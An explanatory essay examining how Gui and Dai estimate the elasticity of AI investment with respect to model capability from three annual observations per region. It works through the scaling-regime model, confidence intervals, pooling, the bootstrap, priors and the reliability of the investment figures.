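# Estimating how AI investment scales with model capability from a few annual observations

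## What the elasticity means and why forecasters want it

AI investment and model capability have grown over the same years, and some forecasts of the industry's revenue, spending or electricity use depend on an assumption about how closely the two move together. Economists measure this relationship with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. If a model's test score rises one percent, from 50 to 50.5, and buyers will then pay three percent more for it, the elasticity of their willingness to pay with respect to the score is 3. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) estimate this elasticity for the United States, China and the European Union from three annual observations each, and use it to study whether AI's growth will speed up or slow the move to renewable power.

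The percentages compound over larger changes. With an elasticity of 2, a ten percent gain in capability multiplies willingness to pay by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and a doubling multiplies it by four.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up AI research, defines elasticity more strictly. The change in the input must cause the change in the output, while all other inputs stay the same. Comparing one year with the next doesn't hold the other inputs constant, which causes much of the trouble with estimates for AI.

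### The power law and the fitted line

On most curves the elasticity differs from point to point. A power law is the exception. Write w for willingness to pay and x for capability, and suppose that

w = θx^λ.

The constant θ (theta) is the market size, meaning what buyers would pay at x = 1, the highest attainable capability. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of w with respect to x, and it has the same value at every x. Taking logarithms of both sides shows why analysts like this form:

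log w = log(θ · x^λ)
log w = log θ + λ log x

In the second line, log w is a linear function of log x, with slope λ and value log θ when x = 1. Switching from dollars to euros, or from scores out of 100 to scores out of 1, shifts the graph without changing its slope, λ.

An improvement of a given size adds more to what buyers will pay near the top of the scale if λ is above 1, and near the bottom if λ is below 1. With λ = 2, improving from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03θ, and improving from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17θ. With λ = 0.5, the same two steps add 0.13θ and 0.05θ. Gui and Dai associate values above 1 with markets in which small improvements open up new tasks and customers, and values below 1 with markets in which each further gain is worth less.

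Real observations seldom lie exactly on a line, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing one, and the usual rule is ordinary least squares. Each observation has a residual, the vertical gap between the observed log w and the height of the line at the same log x. Least squares selects the slope and intercept that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. With X for log x, W for log w and bars for averages, the slope is

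λ̂ = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)(Wᵢ − W̄) / Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)².

Years in which capability was far from its average therefore pull hardest on the estimate.

The residuals are also the sample's only evidence of how noisy the data are. How much evidence they provide depends on the residual degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. A line has two parameters, so it passes exactly through any two points with different x values, leaving residuals of zero and no way to judge the fit. Three points leave one degree of freedom. Least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with log x, so with three observations any one residual determines the other two. An analyst with three annual figures therefore has, in effect, a single number from which to infer the noise. This is the case for each of Gui and Dai's regional slopes (3.46 for the United States, 3.19 for China and 1.98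 for the European Union).

### A developer with an energy bill

In Gui and Dai's model, a policymaker first decides how much renewable capacity, y, to make available for AI. A developer then chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best performance attainable in the current technological phase. The developer earns θx^λ. Reaching capability x takes kx^(1+α) of energy, where k is the energy used at the frontier and α is zero or more. This form follows research on scaling laws, the approximate power laws that relate model performance to training compute. The value exponent, λ, is important in the model because of how it compares with the energy exponent, 1+α.

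Suppose at first that all energy costs the same, c per unit. The ratio of revenue to the energy bill is then

θx^λ / (ckx^(1+α)) = (θ/ck) · x^(λ − (1+α)).

If λ is larger than 1+α, this ratio rises with x. A developer that cannot cover its energy bill with a modest model may cover it with a better one, and once revenue exceeds the bill, every further increase in x raises profit. The developer therefore goes all the way to x = 1 or, if the bill exceeds revenue even there, builds nothing. Gui and Dai call this market-led scaling and include the case where λ equals 1+α.

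If λ is smaller than 1+α, the ratio starts out very high and falls as x grows. Some capability always pays, but each further step brings in less relative to the energy it takes. Profit peaks where the revenue from a small extra step equals its energy cost:

θλx^(λ−1) = (1+α)ckx^α, so that x = (θλ / ((1+α)ck))^(1/(1+α−λ)).

If the formula gives more than 1, the developer simply stops at 1. This is resource-led scaling in the paper's terms.

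Suppose the energy exponent is 2.5, the energy bill at the frontier is 1, and revenue at the frontier is 1.25. The developer then chooses x = 1 whether λ is 3 or 2. If energy prices rise 20 percent, the developer with λ = 3 stays at the frontier and earns less profit, while the one with λ = 2 cuts capability to about 0.69. If they instead rise 30 percent, the developer with λ = 3 leaves the market and the one with λ = 2 cuts capability to about 0.59. Market-led developers therefore barely change their capability in response to energy prices until the increase is large enough to make them exit.

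The dividing line is 1+α rather than 1. Even when willingness to pay rises more than proportionally with capability, a developer can still be resource-led because its energy use rises faster. Gui and Dai classify the European Union this way because their λ of 1.98 is below their estimated energy exponent of about 2.47.

Energy is only part of the cost of a frontier model. Gui and Dai leave out hardware, buildings and staff, and argue that a non-energy cost common to both energy sources would raise the effective price of compute without changing the comparison between λ and 1+α. This seems right for costs that rise in proportion to compute, as chip costs roughly do, but is less clear for others. If some expense grew with capability at an exponent higher than λ, it could keep a developer from reaching the frontier even where λ exceeded 1+α.

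In the model, renewable power is cheaper than fossil power but limited to y, so the developer uses it first and pays the fossil price for the remainder. Under market-led scaling, a developer with very little renewable capacity may build nothing. With somewhat more, it builds exactly the model that the renewables can power. Past a threshold, it jumps to x = 1 and buys fossil power to fill the gap. Extra renewable capacity then displaces fossil power but no longer affects capability. Under resource-led scaling, there is typically no jump. The developer starts at the capability that the fossil price justifies, and its emissions fall to zero once renewables cover that level. Further renewable capacity lets it increase capability using only renewable power, until additional capability is unprofitable even at the renewable price.

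The policymaker anticipates all this, and also values AI because better models help society adapt to climate damage. Gui and Dai conclude that market-led scaling can produce an "adaptation trap", in which the policymaker builds enough renewable capacity to bring about frontier AI but stops before the last and most expensive units and tolerates the remaining fossil power. Worse climate damage makes this choice more attractive because it raises the value of adaptation. Under resource-led scaling, worse damage can instead lead to an "adaptation pathway". Cheaper clean power makes higher capability profitable in that case, so the same investment serves both adaptation and decarbonization.

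Neither conclusion follows from λ alone. A market-led developer can remain on clean power if θ is small, or if the last units of renewable capacity are cheap enough for the policymaker to build them all. A resource-led developer goes to the frontier on fossil power if θ is large. Gui and Dai's own calibrated cases show how much this matters:

| Case | Regime | Market size θ (billion dollars) | Capability reached | Share of energy from renewable contracts |
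|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | market-led | 109.08 | 1 | 0.6% |
| China | market-led | 33.65 | 1 | about 71.7% |
| European Union | resource-led | 19.42 | 0.585 | 100% |
| EU parameters with US market size | resource-led | 109.08 | 1 | 12.47% |

The figures for China and the European Union apply once climate pressure is so high that raising it further doesn't change the outcome. With the American market size, both regimes end at the frontier with mostly fossil power. The regime visibly changes the outcome in the two cases with smaller markets, though these also differ in their energy costs. A forecaster who wants to use the model therefore needs λ, 1+α and θ together, and an error in λ distorts the forecast most when the market is moderately large.

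### Worth, cost and funding

The value exponent describes what capability is worth to buyers. Two other relations connect money with capability, and forecasters can easily misapply an elasticity estimated for one relation to another.

Anyone who wants to predict revenue from the capability of future models needs to know how the two are related. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a version of this relation in a 2026 update of its timelines to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. One of the group's methods relates the annualized revenue of the leading model developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research organization Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the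 index. The group extrapolates that relation and then guesses what revenue would correspond to the milestone.

A simpler method, which needs no elasticity, is to extrapolate revenue over calendar time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes one such extrapolation, which reaches 100 trillion dollars a year around the end of 2031, but extrapolates capabilities instead because revenue trends change all the time. When revenue is linked to capability, a slowdown in data-center construction, for instance, can lower the revenue forecast. However, this link requires an additional assumption. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute goes to serving customers, and that even with those constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the capability index.

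If revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, it follows a power law in e raised to the ECI. With capability measured that way, tenfold revenue per 15 points amounts to an elasticity of about 0.15. This is not evidence against Gui and Dai's estimate of 3.46 for the United States, because they measure capability by scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. An elasticity is meaningful only for a given measure of capability, so estimates that use different measures cannot be compared directly.

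The energy exponent concerns the cost of producing capability, which is separate from what buyers will pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues examine the same relation in the other direction, estimating how much capability rises when training compute rises. Again measuring capability as e raised to the ECI, they report an elasticity of around 6.5, which means that ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the index. Forecasters need this relation to predict what models a given supply of chips will yield. Some questions depend on it but not on willingness to pay. For example, in the part of their analysis that holds compute fixed, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for AI progress to accelerate by itself that does not include willingness to pay. Forecasting whether developers will keep scaling as energy becomes more expensive requires both the value of capability and its cost,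 as in the comparison of λ with 1+α.

Another elasticity measures how much developers' budgets grow when capability improves, whether the money comes from sales or from investors. Cunningham and colleagues list this separately from the effect of capability on the wider economy's output. They point out that AI laboratories fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue, so their budgets depend largely on what investors expect. They offer no estimate of this elasticity, and ask for credible estimates of how the laboratories' financing costs change with capability. Forecasters need this funding elasticity to predict AI investment itself, or to predict compute purchases if better models attract the money for the next ones.

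Gui and Dai fit their lines to annual AI investment, which can be read in three ways. The money pays for chips and researchers, so a plot of investment against capability partly shows what capability costs. Investors commit the money partly because recent models impressed them, so the plot also shows how funding responds to capability. Gui and Dai treat investment as a measure of what capability is worth, using it as a proxy for willingness to pay, which nobody can observe directly. They concede that it reflects the willingness to pay that investors anticipate, not the function θx^λ itself. The least-squares slope is the same under all three readings, but it estimates λ only if investment is a good proxy for willingness to pay.

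## Fitting the line to three observations and computing its uncertainty

Each observation in Gui and Dai's regional fits pairs a year's private AI investment, in billions of dollars, with the best MMMU score of any model from the region.

| Year | US investment | US score | China investment | China score | EU investment | EU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.22 | 59.4 | 7.76 | 45.9 | 11.00 | 45.6 |
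| 2024 | 109.08 | 78.2 | 9.29 | 70.3 | 19.42 | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 285.88 | 85.4 | 76.25 | 80.1 | 20.92 | 62.5 |

The Chinese investment figure for 2025 comes from a different source than the rest, and the European score for 2023 is an extrapolation from another test. We assume for now that every figure is correct and consider how much we can learn about a slope from three points.

### The American fit by hand

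Dividing the scores by 100 and taking natural logarithms gives the numbers that enter the regression.

| Year | log x | log w | log x minus its mean | log w minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −0.521 | 4.208 | −0.213 | −0.644 |
| 2024 | −0.246 | 4.692 | 0.062 | −0.160 |
| 2025 | −0.158 | 5.656 | 0.150 | 0.804 |
| Mean | −0.308 | 4.852 | | |

The numerator of the least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns, 0.137 − 0.010 + 0.121 = 0.248. The denominator is the sum of the squares of the fourth column, 0.0452 + 0.0039 + 0.0226 = 0.0717. Dividing the unrounded numerator by the unrounded denominator gives λ̂ = 3.46.

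The line passes through the point given by the two means, so its height at x = 1, where log x is zero, is 4.852 + 3.46 × 0.308, or about 5.917. This is the estimate of log θ, and it implies a market size of about 371 billion dollars. Gui and Dai report the same figure but use 2024 investment, 109.08 billion dollars, as the American market size in their model, because an error that multiplies all the investment figures by the same factor doesn't affect the slope but multiplies θ by that factor.

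The fitted line puts American investment at 61 billion dollars in 2023, 159 billion in 2024 and 215 billion in 2025. Actual investment was higher in 2023 and 2025 and much lower in 2024. The residuals in logarithms are 0.091, −0.375 and 0.284, and their squares sum to 0.230.

The same steps give slopes of 3.19 for China and 1.98 for the European Union. The energy exponent comes from a fourth regression, also on three observations, one for each region in 2024. Gui and Dai pair each region's data-center electricity use that year (177.51 terawatt-hours in the United States, 115.42 in China and 63.51 in the European Union) with its MMMU score and obtain 1+α = 2.47.

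### From residuals to an interval

To judge how far the slope might be from the truth, an analyst first estimates the noise around the line. The usual estimate of its variance is the sum of squared residuals divided by the residual degrees of freedom. For the United States that is 0.230/1, so the standard deviation of the noise, s, is √0.230 = 0.479. The standard error of the slope, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

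s / √Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² = 0.479 / √0.0717 = 1.79.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true slope in 95% of repeated samples. In a large sample, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With three observations it extends 12.71 standard errors, so the interval for the United States is 3.46 ± 12.71 × 1.79, or −19.3 to 26.2. Neither end makes economic sense, because a 10% improvement in the score would cut investment by 84% at an elasticity of −19.3 and multiply it by twelve at 26.2.

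The multiplier is this large because the standard error is itself an estimate, here with only one degree of freedom. This means s equals the true noise level multiplied by the absolute value of one draw from a standard normal distribution. About eight percent of such draws lie within 0.1 of zero. In those samples the three points fall almost on a line, and the standard error is less than a tenth of its proper size. A 95 percent interval has to be wide enough to allow for these samples. The slope's error divided by its standard error follows a t distribution with one degree of freedom, also called the Cauchy distribution. Its 97.5th percentile is the tangent of 85.5 degrees, which is 12.71.

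The multiplier shrinks quickly with each added observation. The last column below shows what the American interval would be with a different number of observations but the same slope and standard error.

| Observations | Residual degrees of freedom | Multiplier for 95% | Interval around 3.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.71 | −19.3 to 26.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | −4.2 to 11.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | −2.2 to 9.2 |
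| 6 | 4 | 2.78 | −1.5 to 8.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.31 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

A fourth year would therefore help more than any later one, because it would cut the multiplier by two thirds. But even with ten observations, the interval would still include zero unless the standard error also fell.

Even at a confidence level of 50 percent rather than 95 percent, the interval for the United States runs from 1.67 to 5.24 and includes 2.47, the estimated boundary between the two scaling regimes. This interval extends one standard error to each side of the estimate. In a large sample, an interval of that width would have a confidence level of 68 percent, but three data points leave only one degree of freedom, which lowers it to 50 percent.

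The estimate of θ is even less certain. The same method gives a 95% interval for American market size at x = 1 of roughly $150 million to more than $900 trillion, the upper end being several times the annual output of the world economy. Gui and Dai have good reason not to use this estimate as the market size in their model, but they do use the three regional estimates together to calculate how much AI adds to the wider economy.

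All these intervals assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Three points are too few to check these assumptions usefully. If the assumptions are wrong, the intervals might be too narrow or too wide.

### A good fit that is not significant

R², the share of the variation in log w that the line accounts for, is 0.79 for the United States. A line comes close to most sets of three points, so a high R² is easy to obtain here and is weaker evidence of a relationship than it would be in many other settings. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated, is 0.30.

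With three points and normal errors, the p-value depends only on r, the correlation between log x and log w:

p = (2/π) arccos |r|.

The American correlation is 0.888, whose arccosine is 0.478 radians, so the formula gives p = 0.30. For p to fall to 0.05, the correlation must reach 0.997, the cosine of 4.5 degrees. Even an R² of 0.99 would leave p slightly above 0.05.

| Fit | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval | R² | p (slope of zero) |
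|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, λ | 3.46 | 1.79 | −19.3 to 26.2 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| China, λ | 3.19 | 2.98 | −34.6 to 41.0 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| European Union, λ | 1.98 | 1.03 | −11.1 to 15.0 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Three regions, 1+α | 2.47 | 0.42 | −2.9 to 7.8 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

Gui and Dai report the standard errors and intervals, and the last two columns are calculated from their data. In the energy regression, the line accounts for 97 percent of the variation, but an analyst applying the usual standard could not rule out that electricity use and capability are unrelated.

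Lack of significance doesn't show that investment and capability are unrelated. The table of raw data shows that they rose together between 2023 and 2025. The test checks whether the pattern is too regular to be a product of noise, and three points are almost never enough to establish that.

### Comparing λ with the energy exponent

The American λ exceeds the energy exponent by 3.46 − 2.47 = 0.99. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

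√(1.79² + 0.42²) = 1.84,

so the difference is about half a standard error. It is about a quarter for China and slightly less than half for the European Union. The independence assumption isn't quite right, because each region's 2024 MMMU score enters both regressions and an error in it would affect both slopes. With differences this small, though, a more careful calculation would hardly change the conclusion.

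Most of the uncertainty comes from λ. In the American comparison, the energy exponent contributes only about five percent of the variance of the difference, so knowing it exactly would barely reduce the uncertainty. Gui and Dai also argue that the scaling-law literature supports the technology side by documenting power laws in detail, while the market exponent has no comparable outside support. They therefore vary λ across their scenarios and keep α fixed.

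This argument supports the shape of the relationship better than it supports the value 2.47. Scaling laws concern training compute, but the regression relates a region's best score to the electricity that all its data centers use, for AI and everything else. The regression also compares regions in one year, whereas each estimate of λ compares years in one region. Gui and Dai acknowledge that α is best read as an assumption of common curvature, informed by the regional differences.

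They say that no regional estimate rejects either scaling regime at conventional levels, but also that the market-led label for the United States is "robust across estimators". The first statement is clearly right, as the half standard error shows. The second refers to a separate exercise that used model prices instead of investment. That exercise gave the same label for the United States but reversed the labels for China and the European Union.

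The two statements are compatible, but the second adds little. If each method assigned one of the two labels at random, they would agree on any given region half the time, and on at least one of the three regions seven times in eight. One agreement and two disagreements is therefore about what chance would produce. Gui and Dai call the price-based labels indicative, pending a formal estimation. "Robust" here means that two rough methods agree, not that the American estimate is precise.

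Gui and Dai conclude that their estimates are anchors for building scenarios, not measured classifications. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, because their scenarios cover both regimes and the results for each hold whichever regime a region is in. But it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know which regime the United States is in.

### Pooling the regions

An obvious remedy is to use all nine observations at once. Gui and Dai do not report such an estimate, but their data are sufficient to compute one. Suppose λ is the same everywhere, while each region has its own market size and hence its own intercept. The common slope then comes from adding up the numerators and denominators of the three regional slopes:

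λ̂ = (0.248 + 0.541 + 0.099) / (0.072 + 0.170 + 0.050) = 3.05.

Nine observations minus three intercepts and one slope leave five degrees of freedom. The standard error is 1.13, the multiplier is 2.57, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 6.0. This interval is about one eighth as wide as the American one and barely excludes zero. Most of the narrowing comes from the multiplier, which falls by a factor of five, while the standard error falls by just over a third. The interval still includes 2.47, near its middle.

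This precision requires assuming that all regions share a single elasticity λ. Given a common energy exponent, the regions would then be either all market-led or all resource-led, and the contrast between the United States and the European Union would disappear. The data are consistent with a common slope, but the regional standard errors are between 1 and 3, so the true slopes could differ a great deal and the difference might not be detectable.

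The pooled figure also depends on how much weight each region gets. It is a weighted average of the three regional slopes, and China has 58 percent of the weight because its scores changed most. China's points also lie furthest from their line, with an estimated noise level of 1.23, compared with 0.48 for the United States and 0.23 for the European Union. Ordinary least squares does not account for these differences in noise. Weighting each slope by its estimated precision instead gives the European Union the most weight and lowers the common slope to 2.41, slightly below the threshold of 2.47, so a routine choice of weights can change the pooled label. The new estimate is no more trustworthy, since each noise level comes from a single degree of freedom.

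Another assumption is that the errors are independent across regions. If enthusiasm for AI raised investment everywhere in 2025 for reasons unrelated to that year's models, the three observations for 2025 would share an error, and the nine observations would contain less information than nine independent ones. We cannot tell from the residuals whether this happened. In any three-point fit, the residual at the middle value of x has the opposite sign to the other two, so only two patterns of signs are possible in each region. The United States and China show one pattern, and the European Union shows the other.

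An analyst can allow for such shared shocks by giving each year its own common shift. This uses two more degrees of freedom and leaves only the differences between regions for estimating the slope. The estimate falls to about 1.3, with an interval from −10.8 to 13.5. Pooling therefore narrows the interval substantially only if the analyst assumes that no common shock moved all three regions.

### Resampling the three points

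The bootstrap works badly with only three observations, though it is a popular way to estimate uncertainty without a formula and seems attractive when the assumptions behind a textbook interval are doubtful. An analyst draws new samples from the observed data with replacement, so the same observation can appear more than once, and recomputes the estimate each time. The analyst then uses the spread of these estimates to approximate the spread across real samples.

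Three observations allow 3³ = 27 ordered resamples, and only ten distinct ones if order doesn't matter. Three of the 27 repeat a single year, so they have no slope at all. Eighteen contain just two different years, so the line runs exactly through two points. The remaining six reproduce the original data. For the United States, the bootstrap can therefore produce only four slopes:

- 1.76, from 2023 and 2024
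- 3.99, from 2023 and 2025
- 10.94, from 2024 and 2025
- 3.46, from all three years

Among the resamples that have a slope, each of the four values occurs a quarter of the time, and a million random draws would produce no other values. A 95% interval from the percentiles of this distribution would run from 1.76 to 10.94. Unlike the textbook interval, it excludes zero, but only because investment rose along with capability between every pair of years, so no resample can slope downward.

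Another version of the bootstrap keeps the capability scores fixed and resamples the residuals around the fitted line. It yields more distinct slopes, all between 1.50 and 5.41. Its standard error is 1.03 instead of 1.79 because it treats the residuals as the full noise, even though the fitted line has already absorbed part of it.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), a guide for statistics instructors, describes a milder form of this narrowness for averages. The bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((n−1)/n), which is 0.82 for three observations. In a survey with separate groups, n is the size of each group, not the total. The guide gives the example of a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each group, where the factor was √(1/2), or 0.71. Resampling within each region would create the same problem for the pooled regression,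 no matter how many regions an analyst added.

More resamples cannot fix this, because they only approximate the distribution that the original data imply. For the smallest samples, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* suggests that extra assumptions, such as a particular family of distributions, may work better than resampling. The interval from −19.3 to 26.2 uses such an assumption, that the errors are normal.

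### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about λ before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it. If the analyst uses a flat prior, which makes all values of λ and of the logarithm of the noise level equally plausible, the updated distribution for the United States is the same t distribution as before, so its central 95 percent again runs from −19.3 to 26.2.

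If we treat the threshold of 2.47 as exact, this distribution gives a 66 percent probability that the United States is market-led, 58 percent that China is, and 64 percent that the European Union is resource-led. These probabilities are only moderately above 50 percent, and including the uncertainty in the threshold would move them closer to it.

Gui and Dai's model requires λ to be positive, which is sensible because buyers are unlikely to pay less for a better model. Ruling out negative values for this theoretical reason raises the American probability from 66 to 78 percent without any new observation.

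Narrower priors matter even more. Suppose one analyst expects λ to be about 1.5 and another expects 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also, generously, that the noise level is known to be exactly 0.479, so that the American estimate of 3.46 has an exact standard error of 1.79. The updated estimate is an average of the prior mean and 3.46, weighted by the inverse of their variances. The data's share of the weight is

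(1/1.79²) / (1/1.79² + 1/1²) = 0.24.

The first analyst's final estimate is 1.97 and the second's is 3.49. The first analyst's probability of market-led scaling rises from 17 to 28 percent, and the second's from 85 to 88 percent. The estimates remain on opposite sides of the threshold because the prior has about three quarters of the weight in each.

A prior can still be useful if it rests on good evidence from elsewhere, such as studies of how buyers choose between models. The result then comes mostly from that evidence, and a forecaster should report how the result changes under a different prior.

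### How many observations would be enough

Suppose future observations had the same noise as the three American ones, and scores with the same spread. The standard error would then fall with the square root of the number of observations, n. The standard deviation of log x across the three years (dividing by three) is 0.155, so the standard error is roughly

0.479 / (0.155 √n) = 3.1 / √n.

Distinguishing 3.46 from a threshold known to be 2.47 requires the gap of 0.99 to be about two standard errors, which takes (2 × 3.1/0.99)², or about forty, independent observations. The same calculation gives about fifty for the European Union and about two hundred for China, where the noise is greater.

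Even with forty observations, the chance of a clear answer for the United States would be only 50 percent. If the true elasticity were 3.46, about half of all samples would produce a lower estimate, and most of those would fail the test. An 80 percent chance would require about eighty observations.

These numbers are rough because the noise level is also estimated from only one degree of freedom. The 95% interval for the noise level runs from 0.21 to 15. About eleven observations would be enough at the lower end, but it would take tens of thousands at the upper end.

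Simulations in biology, where small samples are common, give a similar order of magnitude. Jenkins and Quintana-Ascencio (2020), in *A solution to minimum sample size for regressions*, generated sets of 50 points from flat, straight and curved relationships. They drew samples of 4 to 50 points, a hundred for each size, and checked whether a standard criterion for comparing models picked the correct shape. Eight observations were enough when there was very little noise, but with more noise the criterion was reliable only from about 25, which they recommend as a minimum. They also found that adjusted R², a version of R² that penalizes extra parameters, could not distinguish straight lines from curves.

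Jenkins and Quintana-Ascencio's smallest samples had four and five points. With four, the criterion always favored a curve, even when the data had no trend, and with five it usually favored a flat line. They explain the first result by noting that a plausible curve always exists for four points, but the criterion's correction for small samples is probably also responsible. The correction has n − k − 1 in its denominator, where k is the number of estimated parameters including the noise variance. This is negative for a curve fitted to four points and for a straight line fitted to three, so the criterion cannot be applied to Gui and Dai's regressions.

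The recommendation of 25 observations concerns the shape of a relationship, but the number needed to distinguish a slope of 3.46 from one of 2.47 depends on the noise and on how widely capability varies. With annual data, collecting forty observations would take until the 2060s. Quarterly figures would arrive sooner, but investment in one quarter resembles investment in the next, so forty quarters would contain less information than forty independent observations.

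The benchmark's maximum score of 100 is another obstacle. The best American score was 85.4 in 2025, so all later observations at or above that level must have a log x between −0.158 and 0. If they were spread evenly over that range with the same noise as before, it would take more than three hundred of them to distinguish 3.46 from 2.47.

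## Checking the investment figures

The intervals so far reflect only the scatter of the points around a line and were calculated as if every investment figure were correct. Gui and Dai take eight of their nine figures from three editions of the AI Index, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The ninth, China's figure for 2025, comes from elsewhere, and whether China counts as market-led depends on that figure alone.

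### What the AI Index counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its investment data mainly from Quid, whose database of AI-related deals covers mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings and private investment. Gui and Dai use only private investment, meaning financing rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Private investment came to $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, out of $581.7 billion for all four types of deal.

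The series consists of financing rounds, so it leaves out what large companies spend on AI from their own profits. It also leaves out government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI also counts about $20.4 billion of public AI contracts and grants in the United States between 2013 and 2024.

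The investment series includes many companies that have little to do with the models MMMU tests, such as those working on medical AI, autonomous vehicles and data management. Companies working on generative AI, the category closest to those models, received 57 percent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, but only 15 percent in Europe and 12 percent in China.

The European figures also seem to cover more than the European Union. Gui and Dai use Stanford HAI's $20.92 billion for 2025 as the EU figure, but Stanford HAI labels it "Europe". The four EU countries among the world's top fifteen together received $10.4 billion, and no other EU country received more than $0.97 billion, so the total almost certainly includes the United Kingdom's $5.9 billion. Including the United Kingdom has little effect on the slope if its share of the total was stable.

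Gui and Dai take each year's figures from the edition that first reported them, although Quid's data change between editions. For 2024, the changes in the totals are small. Total corporate investment for that year went from $252.3 billion in Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) to $253.0 billion in the 2026 edition. The growth rates in the 2026 edition imply American investment of about $109.9 billion in 2024, compared with the $109.1 billion in the regression.

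The figures for 2023 may have changed more. Gui and Dai's three regions add up to 82 percent of the worldwide total that the 2026 edition gives for that year, but to 91 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. Either the rest of the world's share roughly halved between 2023 and 2024, or Quid has since added deals to its 2023 data. If the American figure for 2023 were ten percent too low, correcting it would reduce the American slope from 3.46 to 3.17. Taking all three years from the newest edition would avoid the problem.

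### Which undercounts change the slope

Suppose the index records a share s of true investment. Then

log(recorded investment) = log s + log(true investment).

If s is the same every year, log s shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An index that missed half of all investment every year would therefore still give the right λ, provided that investment is a good proxy.

If s changes, the recorded slope equals the true slope plus the slope of log s on log x. If coverage improves while scores rise, the fitted line is too steep. The effect can be large because scores vary little. Recording ten percent more of American investment in 2025, with the other years unchanged, adds 0.20 to the American slope. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and if Quid counted the whole amount that year, leaving out this one deal would lower the slope from 3.46 to 3.14.

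### China's 2025 figure

Gui and Dai use Quid's figures for China in 2023 and 2024. For 2025 they use $76.25 billion, although the 2026 edition of the AI Index reports $12.41 billion. Their figure comes from Second Talent's web page of Chinese investment statistics, which lists total AI investment of $125 billion, 61 percent of it from private investors.

Gui and Dai justify the new figure by noting that Stanford HAI acknowledges its own figure may be too low for China, and that Quid leaves out the internal research spending of the country's large technology companies. Both points are correct, but they concern different gaps. Stanford HAI's warning is about government funds, which Gui and Dai exclude from the new figure by taking only the private 61 percent. Most of what the new figure adds is the companies' own spending, which Quid also leaves out for 2023 and 2024 and for the United States.

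Gui and Dai check the $76.25 billion figure against company disclosures. They count 120 billion yuan for Alibaba, 150 billion for ByteDance and 18 billion for Tencent, and assume that 35 to 65 percent of the research budgets of Huawei, Xiaomi, JD.com and Baidu goes to AI. Together, these put corporate spending between $56 billion and $68 billion. Adding Quid's $12.41 billion gives a range of $68.41 billion to $80.41 billion, which contains the original figure.

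The check makes it plausible that Chinese companies and their investors together spent about that much on AI in 2025. But it doesn't show that the figure is comparable with those for the two earlier years, and the slope depends on that comparison. The table shows the Chinese slope for three versions of the series, in billions of dollars.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | λ | Regime (threshold 2.47) |
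|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Dai's | 7.76 | 9.29 | 76.25 | 3.19 | market-led |
| Quid in all years | 7.76 | 9.29 | 12.41 | 0.74 | resource-led |
| Quid plus corporate spending in all years | 27.1 | 33.65 | 68.4 | 1.38 | resource-led |

The last row is calculated from the lower estimate of corporate spending in 2025, $56 billion, on the assumption that this spending had grown at the same rate as corporate AI investment worldwide. Gui and Dai make this assumption for 2024, for a different purpose, and the table extends it to 2023. Starting from the upper estimate gives nearly the same slope, 1.40.

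The global growth rate may be wrong for China, where companies could have raised their AI budgets faster. For the broader series to put China above the threshold, Chinese companies' internal AI spending would need to have grown by a factor of about 2.8 in each of the two years. Company accounts for 2023 and 2024 could show whether it did. Until someone collects them, either of the consistent series is better for estimating the slope than the mixed one, and China is resource-led under both.

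That label isn't statistically firm either. With Quid's figures throughout, the 95% interval for China runs from −3.6 to 5.1, which is much narrower than before but still contains the threshold. Using Quid's figure for 2025 also lowers the pooled estimate for the three regions from 3.05 to 1.62. Gui and Dai list the change of source among their caveats and say that present data don't determine China's regime, but they don't report what the slope would be without the change.

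### Setting the market size

An undercount that doesn't change λ still distorts θ. This is one reason Gui and Dai take the market size from 2024 investment instead of the regression. Another is that the regression's θ is an average over 2023 to 2025, while their electricity figures are for 2024. They could have solved w = θx^λ for θ using the 2024 values, which would give about $255 billion for the United States, but they consider investment too rough a proxy for this calculation.

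For China, Gui and Dai use $33.65 billion, which is Quid's $9.29 billion plus an estimated $24.36 billion of corporate spending. They therefore use one Chinese figure for 2024 to estimate λ and another, more than three times as large, to set θ. In their calibration, running a frontier model in China entirely on renewable power costs about $13.2 billion, so the developer would build nothing with a market size of $9.29 billion but reaches the frontier at $33.65 billion. They report that raising θ by another five percent cuts the share of energy from renewable contracts from about 72 to 45 percent.
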